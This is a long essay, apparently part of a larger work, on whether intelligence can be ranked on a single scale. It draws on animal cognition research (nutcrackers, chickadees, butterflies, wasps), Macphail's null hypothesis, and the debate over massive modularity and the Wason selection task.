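# Is intelligence one scalable quantity? The argument from niche-adapted minds

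## The claim that there is no single scale of intelligence

Many biologists and psychologists deny that different kinds of mind can be compared on a single scale of intelligence. People commonly make such comparisons when they say that humans have more intelligence than dogs, just as one person has more than another, or that a future machine might have more than any human. These researchers argue that natural selection has fitted each species' mind to a particular way of life, and that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning between minds that fit different lives. Some critics of AI forecasts go further and conclude that "smarter than human" has no definite meaning.

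Clark's nutcracker, a mountain bird of the crow family, illustrates the difficulty. Each autumn one bird gathers more than 30,000 pine nuts and buries them in up to 5,000 caches, and according to Medical Xpress' *Memory researchers study nutcracker brain* (2006) it relies almost wholly on memory to find them again in winter. Stanford University's *Finding Hidden Caches* puts the birds' success rate at about two attempts in three early in the year, before rodents start raiding the stores, so they are not digging at random. Smell does not explain their success either, because in experiments reviewed in *Behavioural and neural bases of orientation*, food-storing birds searched just as accurately after experimenters had removed the food, provided that the nearby landmarks stayed as they were.

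Indiana Public Media's *Food Caching* concludes that nutcrackers "have us beat" at remembering where things are. That is probably right, though the comparison rests on what people manage in daily life and not on a shared test. (The first direct laboratory test of the birds' visual memory capacity, *Examination of long-term visual memorization capacity in the Clark's nutcracker* (2018), used two birds.) But a person can also read a map, keep accounts and follow a recipe, and no nutcracker can. To say which is smarter overall, someone has to decide how much remembering hidden seeds should count relative to skills like keeping accounts, and nothing about the bird or the person determines those weights.

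### The ladder of nature and its critics

For a long time naturalists hardly asked whether intelligence had a single scale, because they had inherited from Aristotle a ladder of nature, the *scala naturae*, with humans at the top, other mammals below them, then birds and fish, and insects and molluscs near the bottom. Darwin's theory replaced the ladder with a branching tree, but the old vocabulary survived, even in his own writing. *Map, Scale, and Tree in Darwin, Haeckel and Co* quotes *The Descent of Man* (1871) on animals "extremely low in the scale".

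In *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1883), George John Romanes, to whom Darwin had given his manuscripts on psychology, drew a diagram with fifty numbered levels of mental "elaboration". Animals reach no higher than level 28, which dogs and apes share. Romanes placed each group largely by the faculties and emotions he could find evidence for. For example, he put fish at 21 for jealousy, anger and play, ants and bees at 24 for sympathy, and birds at 25 for pride and emulation. Another column matched the levels to the ages of a human infant. Some of the evidence was thin. He included benevolence partly because of a letter about a cat that had carried fish bones out to a starving stranger. His ranking of minds also differed from the zoological ranking of animals, since it placed bees three levels above fish.

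Thomas Whittaker's 1884 review in the journal *Mind* criticized Romanes for showing mind developing "only in a single line". Whittaker argued that two animals could be at the same general level and still have quite different types of mind, depending for example on which of their senses were sharp. If minds had evolved, he reasoned, they should fall into branching groups as bodies do, and should be pictured as a family tree.

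Eighty-five years later William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell made a related case, mainly against the comparative psychology of the 1960s. Their targets included the work of M. E. Bitterman, who had tested goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys on two kinds of learning task. In one of them, serial reversal, the animal learns which of two choices brings food, and the experimenter then repeatedly swaps the two to see whether the animal adjusts faster each time. Bitterman sorted the results into "ratlike" and "fishlike" and wrote of what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale". Hodos and Campbell answered that there is no such scale. Living species are at the tips of the branches of an evolutionary tree, and a rat is no higher on it than a goldfish. Rats also did not descend from goldfish, so a series of living species cannot represent the stages through which intelligence evolved.

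In *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (1987), the source for this account of the dispute, the psychologist Euan Macphail granted that the criticism was fair. Even so, Greenberg defended a modified ladder of "integrative levels" in 1995, and Rigato and Minelli (2013) found talk of higher and lower organisms still common in academic writing.

In 2016, Frans de Waal, a primatologist at Emory University, gave the best-known statement of the view that every species thinks in its own way, suited to how it senses the world and how it has lived. In his essay *What I Learned From Tickling Apes*, first published in the *New York Times*, he asked how likely it was that nature's richness "fits on a single dimension". In *To Each Animal Its Own Cognition*, published in The Scientist, de Waal also uses the idea of the *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as one kind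 of organism perceives it. For an eyeless tick on a grass stem, that world includes the smell of butyric acid from a passing mammal. De Waal prefers "evolutionary cognition" to "animal intelligence", according to Scientific American's review *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart*. The reviewer compared the usual tests of animals to judging Michael Jordan's basketball by his batting average in minor-league baseball.

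De Waal also wrote that it "makes no sense to compare" human cognition with that of an octopus or a bat. Yet in the same essay he compares species one ability at a time. He says that nutcrackers remember locations better than he does, and that the skills of crows and their relatives often match those of primates. These examples count against combining such abilities into a single overall score for intelligence.

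### The argument, step by step

A *niche* is the set of conditions, foods, dangers and companions that a species lives with. The nutcracker's niche includes pine seeds that are plentiful in autumn and have to last the winter. An *adaptation* is a trait that natural selection has shaped because it helped the animal's ancestors survive and breed. The nutcracker's memory for places is probably one. A *domain-specific mechanism*, or module, is a mental mechanism that works on one kind of problem or information, such as song learning in songbirds. A *domain-general mechanism* is one that an animal can apply to many unrelated kinds of problem. An example is the capacity to learn that one event predicts another, whether the events are a smell and an illness or a lever press and a food pellet.

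With these in hand, the argument goes as follows.

1. Natural selection favours solutions to the problems that a species meets in its own niche.
2. Such solutions are specialised, because different problems call for different mechanisms.
3. A mind is therefore a bundle of specialised mechanisms.
4. A bundle of unlike abilities has no natural total.
5. So "more intelligent" is undefined between two minds that hold different bundles.
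6. "Superhuman intelligence" means more intelligence than any human has, so it is undefined too.

Biologists mostly argue for the early steps. The technology writer Kevin Kelly takes the argument to its last step, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun reaches a similar conclusion by denying that general intelligence exists.

Few people dispute step 1, which is close to a definition of what selection does, but step 2 does not follow from it. Macphail objects that two species in different niches can still use the same devices to solve their problems, because some problems occur in every niche. Any animal benefits from detecting which events lead to which, whether it lives in a forest or a pond. Selection acting separately in many niches could therefore have kept the same general mechanism in each.

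Even an exceptional ability need not depend on a separate mechanism. *Finding Hidden Caches* treats the nutcracker's skill at finding its caches as an enhancement of a spatial memory that is widespread among birds. On that account, the nutcracker has more of an ability that a titmouse also has.

Step 3 overreaches in a different way, since evidence that a mind contains specialised mechanisms is not evidence that it contains nothing else. The argument depends most on step 5, which also has a gap. Macphail pointed out that if one species could solve a wider range of problems than another, it would be reasonable to call it more intelligent. We can make that judgement without calculating a total for each species. The lack of a total is a problem when comparing pairs like the bird and the bookkeeper, where each is better than the other at something.

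### Four claims under one slogan

"There is no single scale of intelligence" can mean that species have no rank order, that minds contain no general mechanism, that abilities do not vary together, or that no scalar measure is principled. A scalar measure is a single number for comparing any two minds, and it is principled if something other than the measurer's taste determines how it is constructed. Writers shift from one of these claims to another, but each needs its own kind of evidence, and a result that refutes one may not refute the others.

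The evolutionary tree is enough to refute a ranking of species by descent, but testing a ranking by performance requires giving different species equivalent problems, which is very hard. When experimenters cut rats' reward from 256 food pellets to 16, the rats ran more slowly than rats that had only ever had 16, as if disappointed. Goldfish whose reward was cut from 40 worms to 4 did not slow down at all. Bitterman took this to show that fish form no expectations. But rats in a runway also fail to show the effect when the reward is sugar water and the experimenter weakens it, and Bitterman later found that goldfish do learn the kind of association he thought expectation required. An animal may fail a test because of the reward, the apparatus or its eyesight, so researchers have to vary all of these before attributing the failure to a difference in intellect, and they have rarely done so.

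After surveying such work, Macphail concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated any difference in intellect, of kind or of degree, among non-human vertebrates. (He attributed the human advantage to a device for acquiring language.) He would agree with de Waal that goldfish, pigeons and chimpanzees have no rank order, but for a different reason. He thinks they are equally intelligent because they share a general capacity to solve problems. So one can deny the ranking and still affirm a general mechanism.

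Watching animals in their natural settings cannot settle whether their minds contain a general mechanism, because a bird that forages brilliantly in its own wood might be using either a foraging device or an all-purpose learner. Macphail proposed setting animals arbitrary problems unlike anything in their niche. Failure would strengthen the case for pure specialisation, but a large variety of species learn such tasks. Defenders of specialisation reply that complex systems often respond to inputs they were not designed for, so success in the laboratory may be a by-product of some special-purpose device. However, the psychologist Sam Revusky noted that different devices in different species ought to produce different by-products. If pigeons and rats turn out to have much the same "surplus" ability, a shared general mechanism is the simpler explanation.

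The special mechanisms still exist. Macphail imagined a songbird and another kind of bird that perform alike on every laboratory problem, although only the songbird can learn songs. He would say that the two have the same general capacity and that song learning is not part of it. Lockard, another critic of comparative psychology, had written in 1971 that what psychologists used to call intelligence was "an aggregate of special abilities", and he would presumably have included song learning among them.

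The claim that abilities do not vary together is statistical. To test it, researchers give many individuals a range of tests and see whether those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. People do show this pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold and summarise with a statistical factor called *g*. But the presence or absence of such correlations reveals little about whether abilities share a mechanism. The heart and the lungs are separate organs, yet good nutrition could strengthen both in the same people. Conversely, if every member of a species had an equally good general learning mechanism, that mechanism would produce no correlation, because correlation requires individuals to differ.

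The biologist P. Z. Myers (2016) merges the claims in *On the absurdity of g*, quoting de Waal on the many peaks of animal cognition and then moving to "the mythical g" in humans. But differences between bats and octopuses are not evidence about whether people with large vocabularies also tend to be good at puzzles. Myers does make one relevant argument, about savants, such as a man with an IQ of 40 who can sculpt a lifelike animal after a glimpse of it. Such people show that one ability can far exceed a person's others. However, Myers quotes an estimate that there were perhaps fewer than a hundred savants with such exceptional memories in the last century, and a hundred exceptions would not eliminate a correlation across millions of people.

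The claim that no scalar measure of intelligence is principled rests partly on arithmetic. In an invented example, the nutcracker scores 9 for finding hidden food and 1 for learning new tools, while a person scores 2 and 8. If the first ability has a weight of *w* and the second a weight of 1 − *w*, the bird's total is 1 + 8*w* and the person's is 8 − 6*w*, so the bird scores higher whenever *w* is more than one half. More careful testing would make the four scores more accurate, but it would not determine *w*.

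An opponent has to show where the weights come from, for instance by deriving them from a definition of intelligence that people have independent reason to accept. Correlations between abilities can help, but they don't settle the matter. If abilities rise and fall together closely enough across the minds being compared, almost any reasonable set of weights will rank those minds in nearly the same order.

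## How animal learning and memory fit the animal's way of life

The niche argument depends on evidence that animals learn and remember in specialised ways. The most famous evidence comes from an experiment on thirsty rats, done when many psychologists assumed that an animal could learn to connect any signal with any consequence about equally well. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave the rats flavoured water and set off a light and a noise with each lick. They then gave some of the rats electric shocks and made others ill with X-rays or a drug. Afterwards they presented the flavour separately from the light and noise to see which the rats had learned to avoid.

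The shocked rats avoided the bright, noisy water but kept drinking the sweet water, and the sick rats did the reverse. The rats must have been able to notice both signals, since each worked well with one of the punishments. The groups had only about ten rats each, and according to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a history by a later researcher in the field, the experiment lacked important controls. For example, a rat that has been ill might become wary of strong flavours in general, without linking its illness to a particular one. Later experiments supplied the controls. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the original paper, so he and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shocked rats avoided pellets of a particular size, and sick rats avoided a particular taste.

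Rats can also connect a taste with an illness that begins hours later, and nobody has found learning over such long delays in other situations. This ability, called the Garcia effect, suits an animal that eats many foods, because bad food can take hours to make it ill. The effect is strong evidence that some learning is specialised for one kind of problem, but much weaker evidence that each species has its own learning mechanisms. Poisonous food is a danger in many niches, and *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion* describes the same kind of learning in snails.

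### Food storing and memory in chickadees

A better test of fit to a niche is to compare close relatives that differ in how much they need some ability. Chickadees are small North American songbirds of the tit family that hide food in autumn and live on it in winter. Early studies compared food-storing species with non-storing ones, and the storers did not consistently remember places better. The storers seemed to rely on a feeder's location more than its colour, but *Adding the neuro to cognition* recounts that non-storing great tits can show the same preference, and that mountain chickadees relied on colour in one task. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* adds that the species also differed in body form and other ways, and nobody could clearly rule out these differences as a cause of their test scores.

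Vladimir Pravosudov, a biologist at the University of Nevada, Reno, avoided much of this trouble by comparing populations of a single species. In 2002 he reported on black-capped chickadees from Alaska and Colorado. According to All About Birds' *Harsh Mountain Winters Have Made Chickadees Smarter*, the Alaskan birds, which face harder winters, stored more food, found it more efficiently and did better on tests of spatial memory. Their hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory for places, was also larger and had more neurons. The differences persisted when researchers reared nestlings from different populations under identical conditions. In *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues (2025) take this as a sign that the differences are probably genetic.

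Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees*, tested whether a good memory helps an individual bird survive. They studied 227 wild mountain chickadees in the birds' home forest. They hung feeders in groups of eight and fitted the birds with electronic leg tags, so that only one feeder in each group would open for any given bird. A bird's score was the average number of wrong feeders it visited before reaching the right one, over its first 20 visits to the group. The team then followed the birds for years. The average lifespan was 2.1 years, but their statistical model predicts 3.1 years for the birds with the best spatial memory and 1.2 for those with the worst.

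This is a correlation, and a bird in good health might both remember better and live longer. A second test makes that explanation less likely. After four days the team switched each bird to a new feeder and measured how fast it adjusted, a task called reversal learning that psychologists often use to measure mental flexibility. Scores on this task were unrelated to lifespan or to scores on the first task, whereas general vigour would probably have helped with both. The researchers also wanted a colour-learning test as a further control but could not run one. The feeders themselves did not keep the better performers alive, since every bird eventually got its seed however many mistakes it made.

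Better memory may also help males to breed. eLife's *Female chickadees look for cognitive skills in male partners* summarises a three-year study by Carrie Branch and colleagues in which about a third of the chicks had a father other than the male at the nest. The outside father had a better spatial score than the male at the nest in 49 of 71 comparisons. Branch's team attributes this to female choice, but another possible explanation is that good foragers have more time to seek matings at neighbouring nests.

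Harsh winters alone do not seem to produce the effect. The great tit stores no food, and *Great tits who remember more accurately have difficulty forgetting* reports that its spatial memory does not vary with the harshness of the environment. Brodin (2025), in *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, calls the storing species spatial memory specialists, but says that the great tit, which is inventive and good at learning by watching others, deserves its reputation as "smartest among tits". Comparing species within this family therefore raises the same difficulty as comparing the nutcracker with the bookkeeper.

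Specialists can have other abilities too. Benedict, Heinen and colleagues (2023) found in *Food-caching mountain chickadees can learn abstract rules* that wild chickadees could learn a rule for where and when feeders would provide food. A remarkable memory for places is good evidence of a specialised ability, but it does not show that the rest of the bird's mind is made up of similar ones.

### Butterflies that remember colours and wasps that remember faces

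If selection can improve one ability by itself, it should be able to improve an animal's memory for one kind of information and no other. It seems to have done so in *Heliconius* butterflies, from tropical America. Unlike other butterflies, they eat pollen, which they collect by visiting the same plants along regular routes for weeks or months. Relative to the rest of the brain, their mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect brain that handle learning and memory, are about four times as large as those of their closest relatives. Most of the extra volume receives input from the eyes.

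Young and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced long-term memory and increased mushroom body plasticity in Heliconius butterflies*, trained six butterfly species to expect food at either yellow or purple feeders. All six learned, but after eight days without those colours, the *Heliconius* species remembered which colour had held food considerably better than the others. Hodge, Alcalde Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-specific long-term memory enhancement in Heliconius butterflies*, then ran nearly the same experiment with smells. They took 211 butterflies from two *Heliconius* species and two related species and recorded whether each preferred orange or lemongrass oil. For four days they rewarded each butterfly with sugar at the scent it had not preferred, while feeders with the other scent held bitter quinine. Eight days later, all four species still chose the rewarded scent more often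 than chance, and *Heliconius* did no better than the others.

The team also tested whether *Heliconius* might get these results by paying more attention to what it sees. They taught three of the species that one combination of colour and scent meant food, then swapped the scents so that the two cues pointed to different feeders. The species did not differ significantly in which cue they followed. The experiments used only two colours and two scents, and remembering a feeder's colour is very different from remembering a route through a forest. Still, these results are hard to explain by a general improvement in memory.

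The paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus* has a narrower specialisation. Females in its small colonies fight to establish a hierarchy. Each has distinctive facial markings, and a wasp that remembers her rivals can avoid fighting them again. *Seeing life in the teeming world* reports that trained wasps learned to tell faces of their own species apart faster than they learned caterpillars, geometric patterns or the faces of another *Polistes* species. The wasps did much worse when experimenters scrambled the features or removed the antennae from the pictures. *Geographic differences in individual recognition linked with social but not nonsocial cognition* (2025) reports that two populations differ in how well they recognise individuals but not in how well they perform on non-social tasks.

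Learning faces doesn't require a special mechanism, though, because general visual learning can be enough. Honeybees have no use for human faces, but *Does Holistic Processing Require a Large Brain?* reports that they learned to pick out one person's photograph from very similar ones, and that common wasps did about as well. *Polistes fuscatus* appears to have an added advantage with one sort of face. Researchers found no discernible difference in the size of the visual regions between wasps that learn faces and close relatives that don't, and *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* suggests that minor changes to existing circuits were enough to produce the difference in learning.

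### How typical these cases are

The studies of chickadees, butterflies and wasps are the field's successes, and the wider evidence is more mixed. In *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025) collected 45 studies of 26 species in which researchers had tested individual animals and then recorded how they fared. Of the 211 relationships reported between a test score and some measure of survival or reproduction, 149 (71 per cent) were not statistically significant. Among the rest, higher scores were associated with better survival or reproduction in 48 cases and worse in 14.

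Even this may overstate the link. Studies with larger samples were less likely to report one, as one would expect if some of the positive findings were flukes. About 70 per cent of the significant relationships held only under some restriction, such as in one sex, and none of the researchers had registered their plans in advance, so it is hard to know which restrictions they thought of after seeing the data.

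A study can also easily miss a real benefit. Many of these animals live for years, but researchers usually counted the young from a single season, which is a poor guide to the lifetime total. That may be why links with survival were more common than links with reproduction. A hungry animal may try harder at a test than a well-fed one, regardless of ability. Selection may already have spread a useful ability through the whole population, leaving too little variation to measure, or the ability's benefits and drawbacks may cancel out. Madden's team also counted significant results without weighting them by size, because they judged the studies unsuitable for a formal pooled estimate.

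The review found that links to survival and breeding were more likely for broad abilities, such as problem solving, than for narrow ones, such as memory for places. This is awkward for the niche argument, which would lead us to expect the opposite. The review suggests that a problem-solving test may draw on several narrow abilities at once, making it more likely to include one that matters. It is also possible that selection acts on the broader ability directly.

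The review and the *Heliconius* paper both appeared in a 2025 issue of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* that gives a good idea of what many researchers now think. In *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, the issue's editors, Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), reject the old ranking of species with primates at the top and treat each lineage as an endpoint of its own. They consider species that fail primate-style tests as informative as those that pass. This is a view about what to study, and the issue's evidence does not always support a close fit between mind and niche. Rhesus macaques live in strict hierarchies and Barbary macaques are far more tolerant, but a comparison found no difference in their social understanding. The researchers suggest that the two species might use the same skills for different purposes, rhesus macaques to compete for food and Barbary macaques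 to coordinate friendly contact.

### Sensing and moving as part of cognition

All these comparisons try to separate what an animal knows from what it can see, smell or do. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) argue that this is a mistake, because the brain has no line dividing cognition from perception and action. Comparative psychologists usually think of cognition as work on internal representations, mental stand-ins for things that may not be present. On this view, the senses supply the input and the limbs carry out the result, so a fair test should adjust for differences in senses and limbs and measure what lies between. But in primates, for instance, later stages of the visual system also take part in attention, working memory and the handling of numbers, so there is no clear boundary between seeing and thinking.

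A well-known test checks whether babies understand that a hidden object still exists. A baby who fails it sitting down may pass when standing up, or when an experimenter attaches weights to its arms at a certain stage. One argument is that if the test measured an idea stored in the baby's brain, changes to the body should make no difference. But a more traditional psychologist could say that the baby had the idea all along and that sitting prevented it from showing it. Both accounts fit the result, so the test does little to decide between them. A study of three primate species provides stronger evidence that the body matters. The researchers performed sleight-of-hand tricks, and how well a species predicted the outcome depended partly on whether its thumbs could oppose its fingers as human thumbs do. An animal's own hands seem to affect how it understands the hands of others.

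Species can still be compared, and Barton and Barrett do not deny this. They accept that distantly related species can evolve similar behaviour, and they are willing to call it intelligent. But they object to inferring that similar behaviour comes from the same mental process, and to treating intelligence as a quantity that could exist in any kind of body. Their objection is strongest for animals like the octopus, which has most of its neurons in its arms. An amputated arm keeps exploring on its own. It is hard to imagine what adjusting for the body would mean for such an animal.

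The difficulty is much smaller between close relatives, and Barton and Barrett praise work on *Heliconius* as a model. But that work fits poorly with the stronger parts of their argument. Hodge and colleagues found no consistent difference in how the butterflies weighed sight against smell, and earlier anatomical work had detected no change in the sensory pathways that lead to the mushroom bodies. Memory seems to have changed while sensing stayed much the same, and the researchers could discover this only by trying to distinguish the two.

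Experimenters can still compare more distant animals' performance on a stated task, such as choosing the right feeder after eight days, but they can no longer assume that any remaining difference is purely one of intellect. This makes it harder to rank species by intelligence.

### Macphail's null hypothesis and its critics

Macphail faced the same difficulty in the 1980s and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He treated the equal intelligence of non-human vertebrates as a null hypothesis, which researchers should keep until they had ruled out differences in perception, motivation and motor skill, which he called contextual variables. He rejected niche-specific learning mainly because detecting causes helps animals in every niche.

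The butterflies and wasps are not evidence against Macphail, since his claim covered only vertebrates. A defender could also explain the Garcia effect. In almost any niche, something an animal has eaten is more likely to cause sickness than a flash of light, so a general learner that expected this from the start would behave as the rats did. The chickadees are harder to explain. The birds that Welklin and colleagues compared belonged to one species and used the same feeders, with nothing to manipulate, and populations differ in ways that appear to be genetic. Macphail's defender would probably have to class memory for places with song learning, as a special skill outside general intellect. That would save the hypothesis, but "intellect" would cover less of what animals do with each ability excluded in this way.

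Some later work supports his view that species do not differ in kind. In 2011 Damian Scarf, Harlene Hayne and Michael Colombo trained pigeons to peck at pictures of one, two and three items in ascending order. Shown pairs of pictures with up to nine items, the pigeons then put the smaller number first about as reliably as rhesus monkeys had in an earlier experiment. However, similar accuracy after training does not show that the two species learn equally fast.

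In *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020), Colombo and Scarf agreed with Macphail that nonhuman vertebrates show no differences in kind, and attributed apparent ones to contextual variables. But they accepted differences of degree, which his hypothesis also denied. They thought species differ mainly in how much an experimenter has to adjust the conditions before the animal succeeds. Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor rejected more of the hypothesis in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020). They argued from research on birds that species do differ in intelligence, and that some of what birds do goes beyond learning which events go together.

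The choice between one general learner and many special devices may be too stark. Leadbeater and Thornton describe a model by Arnon Lotem and Joseph Halpern in which all animals learn by linking things they experience together. Selection adjusts settings such as which stimuli the animal takes in, how often two things must coincide before the animal links them, and how long the link lasts. A rat could then link taste to illness after a single meal, and a *Heliconius* butterfly could remember a colour for longer than a scent, with both using versions of the same process. The model is conceptual, and nobody has shown that it covers all these cases. But if something like it is right, learning can closely fit an animal's niche while relying on a widely shared mechanism, so evidence of that fit cannot by itself establish that a mind is made up of separate devices.

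## The argument that evolution builds many special-purpose mechanisms

Some evolutionary psychologists argue that the human mind, too, is a collection of specialised devices. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby developed the case from the late 1980s. They hold that people have a great many mental mechanisms, most of which evolved to solve a specific recurring problem of hunter-gatherer life, such as choosing a mate or avoiding poisonous plants. Philosophers call this view *massive modularity*. People are the hardest case for the niche argument to explain, because they play chess and fly aircraft, which their ancestors never did.

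Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, begin with a point about engineering. When two problems need different solutions, a single device for both has to compromise, and two separate devices do not. The body therefore has a heart and a liver, not one organ that pumps blood and removes poisons rather badly. Vervet monkeys climb a tree to escape a leopard, dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and stand up to search the grass for a snake. They have a different alarm call for each, since one call for all three would leave the listeners unsure what to do. (The no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns averages over all possible problems, is a mathematical relative of this argument.)

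The point holds wherever solutions really conflict, but it only makes specialised mechanisms more likely. Cosmides and Tooby also claim that a mind with only domain-general mechanisms could not have evolved, and they give three reasons.

### Three arguments against a purely general mind

The first argument is that what counts as success differs from one part of life to another. Learning by trial and error requires a definition of error. An animal usually makes a reproductive mistake if it mates with a close relative, and also if it refuses to help one. A learner that discovered the first mistake and concluded that it should avoid its family would do badly. Cosmides and Tooby infer that a mind needs as many mechanisms as there are conflicting standards of success. But the example shows only that a mind needs several standards, and one learning process could serve them all. Hunger and thirst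 set an animal different goals, yet the same memory for places can lead it to both food and water.

The second argument is that learners need to know some things they cannot observe in one lifetime. Cosmides and Tooby's example is a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Selection favours helping a relative when *c* < *rb*, where *c* is how much helping reduces the helper's own reproduction, *b* is how much it increases the relative's, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings, *r* is one half. Suppose that helping her brother would reduce a girl's reproduction by 3 units and increase his by 4. Half of 4 is less than 3, so selection favours girls who refuse. She cannot learn this from observation, because the effects on the number of her descendants take generations to appear. Her family will not teach it to her either. Her mother is equally related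 to both children, so selection favours mothers who urge the girl to help whenever *b* is greater than *c*, and her brother has even more reason to ask for help.

This is the best of the three arguments, because no learner, however clever, can extract information that its experience does not contain. Selection must therefore have supplied some of the mind's content, but that content may be simple. For example, people tend to feel little sexual interest in those they grew up with. This link between a cue and a feeling protects them from inbreeding without any knowledge of genetics. Customs can also preserve useful lessons that nobody could have learned alone.

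The third argument is that a mind with no prior idea of which plans to consider would have too many to compare. If a person has *b* options at each of *n* steps, there are *bⁿ* possible plans. Computer scientists call this growth a *combinatorial explosion*. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, imagine someone with a hundred options a minute, who faces a million possible sequences after three minutes and a trillion after six. After an hour the number has 121 digits. Nearly all of these sequences would be useless or fatal, and someone who had to compare them all would starve before finishing.

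The argument rules out unguided search, but general methods can guide a search too. Suppose a person is choosing a six-step plan with ten options at each step, which allows a million possible plans. If she can tell after three steps whether a plan is going well, she can try the thousand ways of doing the first half, keep the best, and then try the thousand ways of doing the second, which takes only 2,000 attempts. If experience has also taught her to ignore all but two of the options at each step, only 64 complete plans remain. Dividing a problem into stages and remembering what worked are useful for many unrelated problems, but both depend on some signal that things are going well.

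Chiappe and MacDonald (2005), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, argue that evolved motives provide this signal. A hungry child tries things that have brought food before, rather than considering every possible movement, and she knows she has succeeded when the hunger stops. Hunger gives her a problem to solve but no fixed solution, so she may cry, copy her brother or make a plan. Chiappe and MacDonald agree that a mind with no inherited goals could not have evolved. In their view, specialised motives made general problem solving worth having.

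Cosmides and Tooby accept that the mind may contain general mechanisms, provided that specialised ones surround them. Tooby and Cosmides add that a specialised mind can use every general technique in addition to its specialised ones. This is a much weaker claim than that the mind consists only of specialised mechanisms.

### Catching cheats in the Wason task

The best-known experimental evidence for one of these devices comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, T, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are told the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other, and they must choose which cards to turn over to check it. The answer is A and 7, because only those cards could break the rule, but according to *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* only about 10 per cent of people choose correctly.

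People do far better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. They see at once that they should check the beer drinker's age and what the sixteen-year-old is drinking, although the logic is the same. *Reason and less* puts the success rate at about 6 per cent for an arbitrary rule and about 80 per cent for a social one. Cosmides (1989) attributed the improvement to a mechanism for detecting cheats, meaning people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Cooperation between unrelated people is hard to sustain if cheats go unnoticed, so our ancestors would have needed to catch them.

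Cosmides obtained similar results with the customs of invented tribes, so familiarity with drinking laws cannot be the whole explanation. She also reversed some of the rules so that the logically correct cards would no longer expose a cheat. Most people still chose the cards that would, which suggests that they were not applying formal logic.

But other explanations also fit. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn from everyday life how permissions work, and apply that knowledge to any rule of the form "to do this, you must first do that". About 60 per cent of their participants solved a version that named no particular action or benefit, against about 20 per cent for an ordinary abstract version. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto (1995) argued that people choose the cards that the wording makes seem relevant. By drawing attention to possible counterexamples,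 they got more than half of their participants to solve some problems that had nothing to do with cheating. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the two standard versions are different tasks, because in one people try to find out whether a rule is true, while in the other they accept the rule and look for someone breaking it.

The experiments show that people reason differently about different subjects, which counts against the view that they apply one set of logical rules to everything. The experiments do not show how narrow the mechanism behind the social version is, or whether people inherit it or learn it.

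### Fodor and the two meanings of "module"

Fodor had made the word "module" popular with *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), but he thought that much of the mind was not modular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists the nine features he considered typical of modules, including speed, automatic operation and a fixed place in the brain. He considered *informational encapsulation* the most important. A system is encapsulated if it cannot use everything the person knows. Visual illusions are the standard example. In a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard, a large monster seems to chase a smaller one down a corridor. The two figures are the same size, but they still look different to people who know this.

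Fodor contrasted such input systems with *central systems*, which decide what to believe and what to do. A person who hears a noise downstairs may think of burglars, the cat, or a son who has lost his key, and almost any fact could be relevant. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argued that no collection of encapsulated modules could reason like this, because how plausible a belief is can depend on everything else a person believes. He also argued that activating the right module requires a mechanism less specialised than the module itself. A cheat detector, for example, has to receive only social exchanges, but these have no particular colour or shape, so something else must first recognise them among situations of every kind.

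Defenders of massive modularity answer that a series of simple detectors might do the sorting, each responding to a crude cue such as a face or an offered gift. Nobody has shown that this would be enough. The defenders also doubt that people consult everything they know, since rough shortcuts might produce much the same behaviour. Fodor had no rival theory and thought science had hardly begun to explain central thought.

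Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, think the two sides disagreed mostly because they were describing the mind at different levels. They distinguish three: the intentional level, which concerns a person who sees, wants and decides; the functional level, which concerns mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs; and the implementational level, which concerns cells and chemistry. On their reading, Fodor was working at the intentional level, and his modules are the parts of the mind that "you" cannot access. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where there is no "you" for a mechanism to be cut off from. Every mechanism at that level takes some inputs and ignores others, so none is more encapsulated than the rest. H. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, had already complained that critics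 kept attacking Fodor's list when evolutionary psychologists meant only functional specialisation. Pietraszewski and Wertz recommend giving up the word "modularity".

Their diagnosis explains much of the dispute, but it weakens the niche argument. If a module is any part with a function, then a mechanism for comparing explanations on any subject would also be a module. A mind made entirely of such modules could still be very general. Changing the vocabulary would not settle the factual disagreement either, because researchers would still need to find out how many kinds of problem each mechanism can work on and how freely the mechanisms share information.

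### How a mind of specialised parts could improvise

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby (2002) distinguish *dedicated intelligence*, which solves a fixed set of problems, from *improvisational intelligence*, which devises solutions to new ones. They believe that people have both, and that the second depends on the first.

They suggest that a mind can widen its range by combining specialised mechanisms. A person can think of the same man as a heavy object, an animal, somebody's son, or an agent with beliefs, and each view of him supports different inferences. The categories are ancient, but a particular combination of them may be new. General methods of reasoning can work safely inside this structure because the specialised parts keep the number of possibilities small.

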